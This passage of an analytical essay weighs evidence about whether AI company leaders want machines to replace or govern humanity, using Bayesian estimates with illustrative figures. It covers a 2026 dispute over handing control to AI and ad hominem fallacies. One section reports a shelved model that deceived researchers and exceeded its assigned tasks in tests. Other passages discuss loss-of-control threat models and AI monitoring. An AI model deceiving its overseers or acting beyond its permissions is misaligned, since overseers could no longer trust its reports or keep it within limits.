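We can combine these reports using likelihood ratios. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method. The claim is that Page told Musk, seriously or not, that human extinction would be fine if AI survived. Suppose that before hearing any of the reports, we would have given this claim a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19.

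The first piece of evidence is Musk's testimony. If there was a 50 per cent chance that he would tell this story in court had Page made the remark, and a 5 per cent chance had Page not made it, the likelihood ratio is 10. This raises the odds that Page made the remark to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 per cent.

Tegmark heard Page passionately defend a related view and use the same insult, though he doesn't report the remark itself. His account would be surprising if Musk had invented the whole thing. If we give it a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 30 to 19, and the probability rises to about 61 per cent.

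We can multiply the ratios this way only if the second witness adds something we couldn't have predicted from the first. The 3 is already lowered to allow for the two men's friendship, since they might share the same mistake if they had compared notes. Musk's other tellings of the story should add almost nothing. Someone who counted five of them as separate witnesses, each with a ratio of 10, would multiply the odds by 100,000 and be practically certain of the story, even though all five tellings came from one man.

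A sceptic might say that Musk's ratio is too high. There could easily be a one in six chance that a plaintiff who wants more than $100 billion would embellish an old conversation without noticing. That would reduce the ratio for his testimony from 10 to 3 and make the final probability about 32 per cent. The sceptic could add that Tegmark was present for a long argument about this subject and recorded no such remark, so his account should have a ratio of 1, which would lower the final probability further, to 14 per cent.

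| Probability beforehand | Ratios 10 and 3 | Ratios 3 and 3 | Ratios 10 and 1 | Ratios 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 61% | 32% | 34% | 14% |
| 20% | 88% | 69% | 71% | 43% |

How likely someone thinks the remark was before hearing the witnesses matters as much as what the witnesses say. Somebody who believes that such talk is common at Silicon Valley parties might start at 20 per cent, while somebody who finds it hard to imagine from the head of a large public company might start at 1 per cent. They could agree about every piece of evidence and still reach very different estimates. Reasonable estimates vary too widely to justify quoting the remark as an established fact or dismissing it as a fabrication.

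### Saying it, believing it and acting on it

Even a recording of Page making the remark wouldn't settle what he wanted. He was arguing with an old friend who raised the subject almost obsessively, and both had been drinking at the party. People in that position often defend a more extreme view than they hold, to win the argument or annoy the other person.

Page seems to have held a considered opinion similar to the remark in 2015. Tegmark describes him as having a developed position, with reasons and worries, and calls him the most influential exponent of what Tegmark names digital utopianism. The evidence that Page thought digital life desirable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that he thought our extinction acceptable. He may no longer hold this view, since opinions on the subject can shift, as Musk's own remarks about humanity as a bootloader did a great deal in twelve years.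 Muskwiki quotes Musk as telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that Page "did not care about AI safety, or at least at the time he didn't", which leaves room for such a change.

The most important claim, that the opinion guided what Page built, has the weakest evidence. Google bought DeepMind while Page was in charge. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any artificial general intelligence. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, while Google accepted them. A man indifferent to the danger might have accepted them too, if that was the only way to get the company. But critics would need to show a decision that went the other way, such as Page rejecting a safeguard his engineers wanted, ideally with a memo explaining why.

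Each of these steps lowers the probability. Suppose there is a 61 per cent chance that Page made the remark, a 50 per cent chance that he believed it if he made it, and a 25 per cent chance that it affected what Google built if he believed it. Even with these more generous figures, the chance that all three are true is about 8 per cent. The total chance that successionist ideas guided Page could be higher, because he could have held the view without ever saying it to Musk.

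### What building shows

Critics often regard the companies' work as the best evidence. They argue that anyone who really feared extinction would stop, so people who carry on must either want it or be lying about the danger.

The argument fails if all the theories predict the same behaviour. A leader who wants machines to succeed humanity builds them. One who fears extinction but expects somebody worse to build them first also builds them, and so does one who thinks the danger is good advertising. If the chance of building is 99 per cent on the first theory and 97 per cent on the others, building is only 1.02 times as likely on the first. Ten more years of building would hardly change that ratio, because a leader who starts building for any of these reasons is likely to continue.

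The way we choose whom to examine also makes it harder to infer motives from deeds. We are interested in Altman, Amodei and Hassabis because they run companies that build advanced AI. Anyone who was frightened enough to give it up, or never to begin, isn't on the list. The people who are on it are therefore almost certain to be building AI, whatever they want.

People who like the idea of machines taking over are plausibly more likely than others to found an AI company. This is a good reason to start with a higher probability that AI leaders hold this view than that people in other jobs do. But that starting probability already takes into account that they build AI, so the same fact can't be counted again as further evidence.

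A leader's decision to keep building AI may be better evidence of how much the leader fears it. Some people with the talent and money to build AI would refuse if they thought it might kill their children. Those who go ahead probably fear it less, on average, or have more confidence in themselves, or care more about the rewards. They could still want humanity to survive.

How leaders build AI can reveal more about their motives than the fact that they build it. If a leader raced even when his company was years ahead, kept a safety discovery from competitors who could use it, or rejected a safeguard that would barely burden his company, his choices would be harder to explain as those of someone who feared human extinction. It would also be hard to explain why a successionist would make real sacrifices to slow down, share safety discoveries or adopt safeguards.

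### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI made a choice that looks like this in September 2026. On the 28th, it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been due in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

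OpenAI certainly gave something up with this decision. According to Gangwar, the company had expected the model to be a major improvement on the already impressive GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, which is valuable in a race with Anthropic and Google. A leader who cared only about being first would have been tempted to release it.

OpenAI probably sacrificed less than it seems, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models, Sol and Luna, only the week before. It gave up sales of GPT-6.1 Astra and perhaps some prestige, but it could keep competing by selling the models it had just released.

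There were also ordinary business reasons to hold the model back. Companies don't want to pay for an assistant that lies to them and opens their applications without permission, and some would sue if it did damage. A scandal would have been especially damaging so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's public accusations. Supporters of the marketing theory can add that the cancellation brought the company headlines about a model too dangerous to sell and praise for its caution.

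By Spence's reasoning, withholding the model is evidence that a leader cared about extinction only if a leader who didn't care would have released it. If withholding it cost $1 billion in sales but saved $1.2 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and trouble with governments, even a leader who cared nothing about extinction would have withheld it. If it cost $3 billion and saved the same $1.2 billion, that leader would have released it, and only someone who thought the added safety worth at least $1.8 billion would have held it back. Outsiders don't know the real figures. Internal forecasts of the model's sales and legal risks would be much better evidence than the announcement.

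Even a successionist might have shelved this model. He could think that a machine that deceives its makers would be a poor successor, or worry that a public disaster would shut his company down before it had built a better one. Suppose the chance of shelving it was 60 per cent for a leader who fears extinction, 50 per cent for one who thinks only of business, and 40 per cent for a successionist. If the first two kinds are equally common, a successionist is about 0.73 times as likely as other leaders to shelve the model, so the decision to shelve it lowers a 5 per cent suspicion that a leader is a successionist to a little under 4 per cent.

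The decision might deserve more weight if it had addressed extinction more directly. Holding back a release mostly protects the people who would have used the model. The company can still run the model on its own computers, study it and use it to help build the next one, and many of the people who fear AI most think humans would first lose control there, inside the company. A leader who feared extinction would have more reason than one worried only about sales to switch the model off, or to stop training larger ones until his researchers understood why this one had lied. He would give up far more by doing so and gain fewer commercial benefits, so it would be much better evidence of what he wanted.

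## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent machines, and that critics took this to be the worldview of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei called the idea absurd the same day. By 5 December, a critic had publicly explained why he didn't believe Amodei.

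The charge against Amodei was about a handover, in which AI directs society and humans live on. Nobody in this dispute accused him of wanting people to die. Some people who would be horrified by extinction think a handover is a good idea.

### The case for letting machines govern

The essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. He goes through several versions of handing control to AI, and Teslo thinks he favours the fifth, titled "God". In that version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that its aims fully match theirs, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

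Alexander treats government as a service, which machines might provide better than people do. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People need government for what it does for them, such as keeping the peace, settling disputes and building roads.
2. What matters about a service is how well someone provides it, not who provides it.
3. A sufficiently capable and well-meaning AI would govern better than any politician.
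4. People would therefore have good reason to let it govern.

Supporters of handing control to AI note that hardly anyone insists on having a person sort the post. According to Mills, they also argue that once the figures show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. They expect AI to become better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters too, and think it would then be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to hand over control.

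The second premise is true of sorting the post but doubtful when applied to politics. The passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. Similarly, a government that builds roads very efficiently still has to decide whether to spend the money on roads or pensions, and voters who disagree about that aren't necessarily making a mistake that a cleverer administrator could correct.

Because Alexander requires that the AI be fully aligned, he could reply that it would value self-government if people did. Asked to arrange the world, it might leave nearly everything to parliaments and families and step in only to prevent a war. But people would then govern themselves with the AI's permission, and if they had been wrong about its aims, they could not take their power back.

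Another argument for handover is that the alternatives may be worse. An obedient superintelligence has to obey somebody, and that person could rule everyone else. OpenAI's founders feared that Demis Hassabis would become such a ruler, and later that Elon Musk would. Handing control to a kind superintelligence might be safer than letting an unkind person control an obedient one. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes handover, but he thinks every alternative he has heard of is worse or too unstable to last, unless people decide not to build superintelligence.

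### Consent and self-government

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a society directed by an AI, or when most of humanity would get to agree to such an arrangement. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. In her view, humans would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, and she doubts they would still be of much use to one another.

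Her point about consent exposes a gap in Alexander's fifth version, in which "we" are supposed to satisfy ourselves that the AI is aligned. Very few people could carry out the tests, and many of them work for the companies that build the AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expects AI to make almost everyone permanently unemployable. He agreed that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI, but said that he lived in a bubble and wouldn't meet them.

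A worldwide referendum would answer part of the objection, but supporters of handover would probably lose it. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and Teslo reports that respondents didn't find these visions desirable.

Even a vote in favour would bind people who hadn't been born yet. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. A permanent handover raises the same difficulty for a whole population. Democracies give a lot of power to judges and central bankers, but they can pass a law to take it back.

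Small risks also add up when a handover is permanent. If the AI's aims had a 1 per cent chance each year of drifting away from ours, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63 per cent. A supporter could reply that a superintelligence would be far steadier. If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, the risk over a century would be only about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and after a permanent handover it would be too late to act on the answer.

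A handover that people could reverse would avoid much of this trouble. It would be much closer to ordinary delegation, which hardly anyone opposes in principle, than to asking a machine to arrange the world as it sees fit.

### The silent consensus

Many people who expect a handover don't defend it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, said in a lecture at Harvard in October that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines become more intelligent than people and take increasing control of companies and governments. He called this a "silent consensus", and said that people hold it because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also told the audience,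 "I despise the silent consensus."

Ball argues against inevitability on the grounds that its believers have a poor record. He said that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment than there is. That is a fair criticism of their timing, but machines could still displace people completely over a longer period. Ball accepts that he may be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI started to beat companies run by people, society might have to abandon "many foundational tenets of liberalism".

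One of his colleagues, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon, is less hopeful. Mowshowitz quotes roon as saying that a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that bet on the future of machines. In roon's view, whatever such organisations set out to do, they end up speeding up the machines' progress and handing more of themselves over to the machines. If that is right, a handover could result from a long series of sensible decisions that nobody thought of as a handover.

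Ball may well be right that the expectation is widespread, but he works for one of Anthropic's main competitors, and he blamed slightly different people in October and November. At Harvard in October, he attributed the consensus to the AI industry, which includes his own employer. In November he told Mills that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added that some of those people do think it's good. OpenAI published his lecture as an essay on 18 November. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) notes that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

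The only figure in circulation is Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with even higher support inside the AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the estimate without giving a sample size or survey question. Teslo was new to San Francisco when she wrote her essay on the subject, so it is safest to treat the number as an informed impression.

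A proper survey would also have trouble with the question, because someone might be glad to let machines run the tax office but appalled by Alexander's fifth version. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that rule by a superintelligence was unavoidable, but not his "preferred outcome", could reasonably have answered either yes or no.

### What Axios reported

The charge against Amodei rested on unnamed sources, things he had said in public, and a slide.

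According to Mills, the sources were people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who described a consensus "among some employees" that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent machines, and that this would often be the right choice if it could be done safely. Those employees could be quite a small group. Readers also can't tell whether the sources still worked at Anthropic or agreed with the view they described. Mowshowitz suspects that the "top AI executives" who were pushing back were mostly repeating a line that often comes from OpenAI. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

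Amodei's public remarks are better evidence, since anyone can look them up. Mills lists four, and they differ a good deal:

- In February 2026 he said in a *New York Times* interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, and that society would need time to adapt. This is approval, but of using machines where human error kills people.
- The same month he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might one day be "needed for the defense of democracy" if enemies deployed them first. This is conditional approval. A weapon that picks its own targets makes a far graver decision than a car does, but it doesn't decide how a society should live.
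- In November 2024 he said that AI systems would become the "PIs", the principal investigators who run research groups, and that "they'll be ordering humans or other AI systems around". This is a prediction.
- In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in 2024, he imagined an economy in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". This is speculation. He offered it as one possibility among several, another being a universal basic income, and added that the machines' judgement could derive from human values.

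Mills's summary overstates the third remark. She writes that Amodei has said AI "should" oversee research, but in the words she quotes he says only that it will. He may have been looking forward to it, since he thinks AI will speed up medicine enormously, but the quotation doesn't show that he was.

The fourth remark is the most awkward for him. Much of what governments do is decide who gets what, so an economy where machines decided this would come close to government by machine. He didn't recommend such an economy, but he included it in an essay about how well things could go.

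Mills also reports that Amodei expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even when humans would make worse decisions. This contradicts the view she attributes to "Amodei and others" that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational once the machine does better.

#### The slide

The most quotable evidence was a slide on which somebody had summed up the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills calls it a product vision slide from several years ago that came to light during litigation. Mowshowitz looked for anything from Amodei supporting the charge, and the closest he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models. He doubts the company fully approved it and says it wasn't Amodei speaking. If he and Mills mean the same slide, they disagree about what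 it was for.

The slide's strength as evidence depends largely on its purpose. If Amodei used it to tell investors what the company was for, it would be strong evidence against him, particularly because he would have been describing a goal rather than a fear. If an employee wrote it for a talk about safety rules, it might have been a joke or a summary of an idea that the speaker went on to criticise. A joke is plausible because the phrase is odd, since people put a thing in a box to stop it from ruling them. The author's name and the slides before and after it would probably show what it was for.

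### Amodei's answer

In a long post on X, Amodei denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI. He added that the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI was a constant theme in the hundreds of pages of essays he had written (quoted in Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*).

The words Amodei rejected came from the headline. In the article itself, Mills described a milder view, that humanity should surrender *some* decision-making power, and reported critics' fears that this would lead to the loss of free will. Almost anyone could truthfully deny the headline's version, so Amodei's denial would have told readers very little if he had stopped there.

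But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), which gives his post in Chinese, he went further and wrote that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He argued that a dictator might be more efficient than a parliament, but people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination to get efficiency or security. This rejects the idea that only the quality of the service matters, so his stated opposition to Alexander's fifth version is as firm as Teslo's.

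Amodei then distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete particular tasks from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating these tasks could save lives and make people richer, but he doesn't think more automation is always better. According to 凤凰网's summary of the post, some uses of AI may have to slow down or pause to give people who lose their jobs time to adapt. People may also want to keep doing some things themselves, even if a machine does them better, so that they still understand what matters to them.

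The distinction fits his earlier remarks about safety and about research groups. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he didn't discuss any of those remarks in his post. Readers therefore have to apply the distinction themselves. It doesn't address the economy in his essay.

It is also unclear how long governing can stay separate from doing tasks. A minister who asks an AI to draft a budget has given it a task. If the AI also collects the figures, models the economy and answers the minister's questions about the draft, the minister may be able to do little more than sign. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this. Castro quotes his prediction that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". In that case, nobody would have handed control to AI, and elections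 would take place as usual.

Amodei accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, is different from other tasks. He wrote that "we may want limits" on it because progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models fully autonomously. But he didn't say where the limit should be, and Anthropic has been moving towards it. In June the company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software, according to 凤凰网. By September the share was over 90 per cent, and the company told investors that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", The Straits Times reports.

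### Whether to believe him

Mowshowitz compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found them consistent. He also thought the charge uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions, as he does when Claude writes code for him. His check was informal and limited to his own knowledge and that of "Opus", which is an Anthropic model and so not an independent source. But Amodei's essays are public, and a critic who found him calling for rule by AI would surely have quoted it by now.

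Connor Williams wasn't persuaded. He argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also thinks the idea is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that the movement is especially influential at Anthropic.

The inference from Amodei's writing is weak if it depends on passages like the four Mills collected, since only one comes close to describing government by AI, and Amodei didn't recommend it. Other leaders' statements are good evidence of their own views but weaker evidence of his, though a chief executive who thought handover was a terrible idea might be expected to notice his colleagues promoting it and object. At least one colleague doesn't promote it. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined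 Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, has rejected the silent consensus.

Even if 40 per cent of the people around Amodei in the movement favour a handover, it is still more likely than not that he doesn't, if we know nothing else about him. Williams had also made up his mind about the wider danger before Amodei said anything. Six days before the Axios report, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too close to the AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future.

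Williams is more convincing when he points out that handing control to AI is extremely unpopular with the public. Anthropic had sold its shares to the public about a week before Amodei wrote his post, so admitting that he favoured government by AI would have been ruinous. He was therefore very likely to deny it whatever he believed.

Mowshowitz and Williams could both be right, since one is describing what Amodei says in public and the other is guessing what he thinks. Amodei's denial is weak evidence of what he thinks, because he could easily give it whether or not it was true. A refusal to deny the accusation would have been stronger evidence. Suppose that 98 per cent of leaders who oppose a handover would deny supporting it when accused, and so would 90 per cent of those who secretly support it. Someone who had put the chance of secret support at 35 per cent would lower it only to 33 per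 cent after a denial, but would raise it to 73 per cent after a refusal.

Amodei's reason for his denial, that legitimacy matters more than efficiency, may be more useful than the denial itself, because people can quote it back at him if he ever supports giving an AI the final say over something important. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei followed the post with an essay that sets out five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. If any of those steps slows Anthropic down while its rivals carry on, it will be better evidence of what he wants than anything he wrote on X.

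Garrison Lovely thinks the argument about Amodei's sincerity misses the point. He says the companies are trying to replace people with machines, which nobody voted for or would vote for, so Amodei can't pursue that goal and also be a democrat. The objection is serious, but it concerns the project rather than what Amodei wants. Inventors don't usually ask for a vote before they put people out of work. Lovely's answer is that a technology as transformative as Amodei expects AI to be needs more consent than a new kind of loom did, and Amodei's own argument against autocracy seems to support Lovely.

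### The rivals' promises

Amodei's competitors had said in November that they wanted people to stay in charge. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and found it hard to imagine humans controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference. According to The Straits Times, Altman also said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch".

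These statements deserve as much trust as Amodei's. They are easy to make, most of the public agrees with them, and they embarrass a competitor. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to machines because they feared it would feed the backlash against AI. That fear gives them a reason to disown the idea whether or not they believe it. The phrase "sales pitch" is also revealing, since someone can object to how a plan is promoted and still go ahead with it.

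Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said that they talk about human control while selling products that automate tasks just as his do. He is right about the products, but if selling increasingly autonomous AI shows that Altman doesn't mean what he says about human control, it shows the same about Amodei.

OpenAI published its fullest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, five days after the Axios report. In it, Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and the company describe human control as their core belief. They call it a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want shared safety standards and consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

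The promise of a limit is the most valuable part, because keeping it could mean holding back a better model that people couldn't keep up with, and so giving up an enormous amount of money. But nobody can tell whether the company has kept to a limit unless it comes with a number, or at least a test that outsiders could apply. "Relative to people" is also ambiguous. OpenAI could respect such a limit by slowing the machines down or by making people more capable, and Altman once thought that people would have to merge with machines to survive.

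Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He didn't think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He also noted that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. By his standard, neither company had shown much to back its promises by early December. Both had said that people must stay in control and that there should be some limit on AI, but neither specified in those statements exactly where it would stop.

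Musk, who still expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", reposted Amodei's denial with the comment "Interesting."

### Having no plan

Mowshowitz believes that most of the leaders don't think a handover is a good solution and know that people don't want one. But he doesn't think they have a better solution. "The Plan is No Plan", he writes. In his view, they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that people and wiser AIs will work out the rest later.

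The most detailed alternative he discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present path humanity would fail and quickly lose control. His plan requires a cap on the speed of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

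Building something without a workable way to keep control of it doesn't show that a company wants to lose control, though a critic may feel entitled to say so. People often go ahead without a plan for securing something they badly want. Plenty of couples, for example, have a baby with no idea how they will pay for a bigger flat, but they aren't hoping to be short of space. By Bratman's test for intention, a company that wanted to lose control would be working out which powers to transfer and when.

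Having no plan can still be reckless, and the longer a leader goes without looking for one, the harder it is to believe that he minds losing control. Useful evidence therefore includes how much money and computing power a company spends on the problem, and whether it slows down when that work falls behind.

The companies do seem to intend one kind of handover, which is giving AI research to machines. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, uses the word "handoff" in its warnings about frontier companies, and wants governments to make them report how much of that work they have automated. OpenAI's forecast and Anthropic's figures for code both point towards laboratories where machines do most of the research. A leader who plans to have AI design the next AI, because it is faster than his staff, intends to give up control of that work as a means to an end. He may sincerely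 want parliaments to keep governing everything else. His critics fear that whoever controls the research will soon control the rest, and Amodei must partly agree, because he wants limits on it.

Teslo told a *New York Times* reporter that some people in San Francisco want "an external force" to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own. She was describing people she had met there, not chief executives, but nobody who wanted machines to take over would hope to be stopped.

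## Incredulity and attacks on the person

Some people decide what AI leaders want without examining any leader, because one possible answer seems too strange to believe. Others stop listening to an argument about AI once they have a theory about why someone is making it. Both groups use a claim about motives to prove more than it can.

### A false choice

Spelled out, the argument that leaders who keep building AI must either be lying about the danger or want it to happen goes roughly like this:

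1. Nobody who thinks a machine could kill everyone would build it, unless he wanted everyone to die.
2. The leaders of several AI companies are building such machines.
3. Therefore these leaders either don't think the machines could kill everyone, or want everyone to die.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Some people build a dangerous thing because they fear something else more, or because they want the benefits enough to accept the risk.

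The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed many people like this. In March 1939, an experiment convinced the physicist Leo Szilard that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He later recalled that he had little doubt that night that the world was "headed for grief". He helped to start the American bomb programme anyway, because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering detailed terms of surrender.

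Joseph Rotblat, another physicist, explained his reasoning in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked colleagues why they were staying. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations would turn out right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. People with these motives could believe completely in the bomb's power without wishing anyone dead.

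But a bomb that destroys a city doesn't kill everyone. The project's scientists did consider whether one might, and at least one of them remembered setting a limit on the risk he would accept. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported him as saying that they would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, denied that there had ever been a real chance. If Compton's memory was accurate, he was the kind of person the first premise describes. A 10 per cent risk, which an AI leader might accept, is more than 30,000 times the limit Buck reported.

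John F. Kennedy accepted much worse odds than Compton would have. He told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had seemed to him "between one out of three and even". He still ordered a naval blockade of Cuba. He believed in the danger and didn't want a war, but he thought leaving the Soviet missiles in place would be worse.

A critic could weaken the first premise to say that *hardly* anyone would build such a machine. That is probably true, but the people who would refuse don't run AI companies.

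### The same mistake in reverse

Disbelief can also protect leaders from suspicion. Someone may reason that no sane person could want machines to replace humanity, so nobody who runs a large company wants it.

Davis, Faggella and Sutton all defend succession in public, so they are counterexamples to the premise that no sane person favors it. Calling them insane for that opinion alone would make the premise true by definition, and we would still need to find out whether any chief executive is insane in that sense. Sutton's career shows that the opinion doesn't prevent success.

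Both mistakes are arguments from incredulity, in which people assume that what they can't imagine can't be true of someone else. Finding a claim surprising can be a good reason to give it a low probability at first, but someone who is certain that nobody could want humanity replaced will dismiss any evidence to the contrary, even a signed confession.

### Attacks on the person

Evidence about Altman's motives is relevant to what he wants, but it can't settle a different question, such as whether AI is dangerous.

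Suppose an engineer called Vera argues that AI could kill everyone because nobody knows how to control a machine much cleverer than its makers. Her opponents could reply in several ways without ever discussing control:

- An *abusive ad hominem* attacks her character: "Vera is a hysteric."
- A *circumstantial ad hominem* points to her situation: "Vera's company sells safety tests."
- *Poisoning the well* discredits her in advance: "Vera is paid to frighten you, so ignore whatever she says next."
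- The *genetic fallacy* judges her claim by where it came from: "Vera got that idea from a film."

Vera may well have got the idea from a film, but she could still be right. The chemist August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and he was right that the molecule is a ring.

After the novelist Charles Kingsley suggested that Catholic priests didn't value truth for its own sake, John Henry Newman, himself a Catholic priest, complained in 1864 that this poisoned the wells, because any denial he made would sound like another lie. AI leaders accused of wanting humanity replaced can end up in the same position. If a critic treats a confession as proof and a denial as what a guilty person would say, no statement by the leader can count against the accusation.

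In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name *Bulverism* to a related habit, which is to assume that one's opponents are wrong and explain how they became so silly. He named it after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father defend a proposition in geometry and his mother reply that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver realised that he would never need to refute anyone.

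Lewis thought people should show that a belief is false before they explain why someone holds it. He gave the example of a man who says he has a large bank balance. Someone has to check the sums to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying the man's psychology won't reveal it. Kulveit's account of why successionism comforts AI researchers would be Bulverism if anyone used it to show that succession would be bad, and so would the marketing theory if anyone used it to show that AI is safe.

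### When the person matters

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), thought logic textbooks were too quick to condemn arguments about people. In one of his examples, a parent tells a child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child answers, "But you smoke." The child has good reason to doubt the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to conclude from this that smoking is harmless. AI leaders who warn of extinction while building AI are in much the same position as the parent.

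Walton recommended asking whether the allegation is true, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the allegation justifies rejecting the argument or only giving it less weight. Character matters in court because the jurors weren't at the scene and have to decide whether to believe the witness. Similarly, it matters when a chief executive says an unreleased model is safe, because outsiders can't test the model themselves.

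Character also matters when someone asks for power. Voters can't inspect the decisions a president will make in three years, so they have to judge the candidate's character. An AI company leader who wants the public to trust him with superintelligence is asking for more power than any president has had. If he wanted machines to succeed humanity, that would be a strong reason to refuse him, however good his arguments about economic growth were.

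People don't need this kind of trust to judge arguments that anyone can check. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that by asking whether executives profit from talk of danger, we can learn "a little about how much to trust the CEOs", but not much about the danger.

Most people seem to find accusations about money very persuasive. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students invented scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism of the research, for example that it had no control group. Others came with a statement that the scientist had a conflict of interest, such as eight years of consulting fees from the powder's manufacturer.

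On a six-point scale, criticising the research reduced support for a claim by 0.63 points on average, and the conflict of interest reduced it by 0.59. Among 199 American adults, the reductions were 0.57 and 0.83, though the difference between those two figures could have been chance. Calling the scientist sloppy had little effect in either group. The participants may have been reasonable to respond this way, since they had little to go on except the scientist's word. But a study by a paid consultant may still be sound, and one without a control group is weak evidence regardless of who paid for it.

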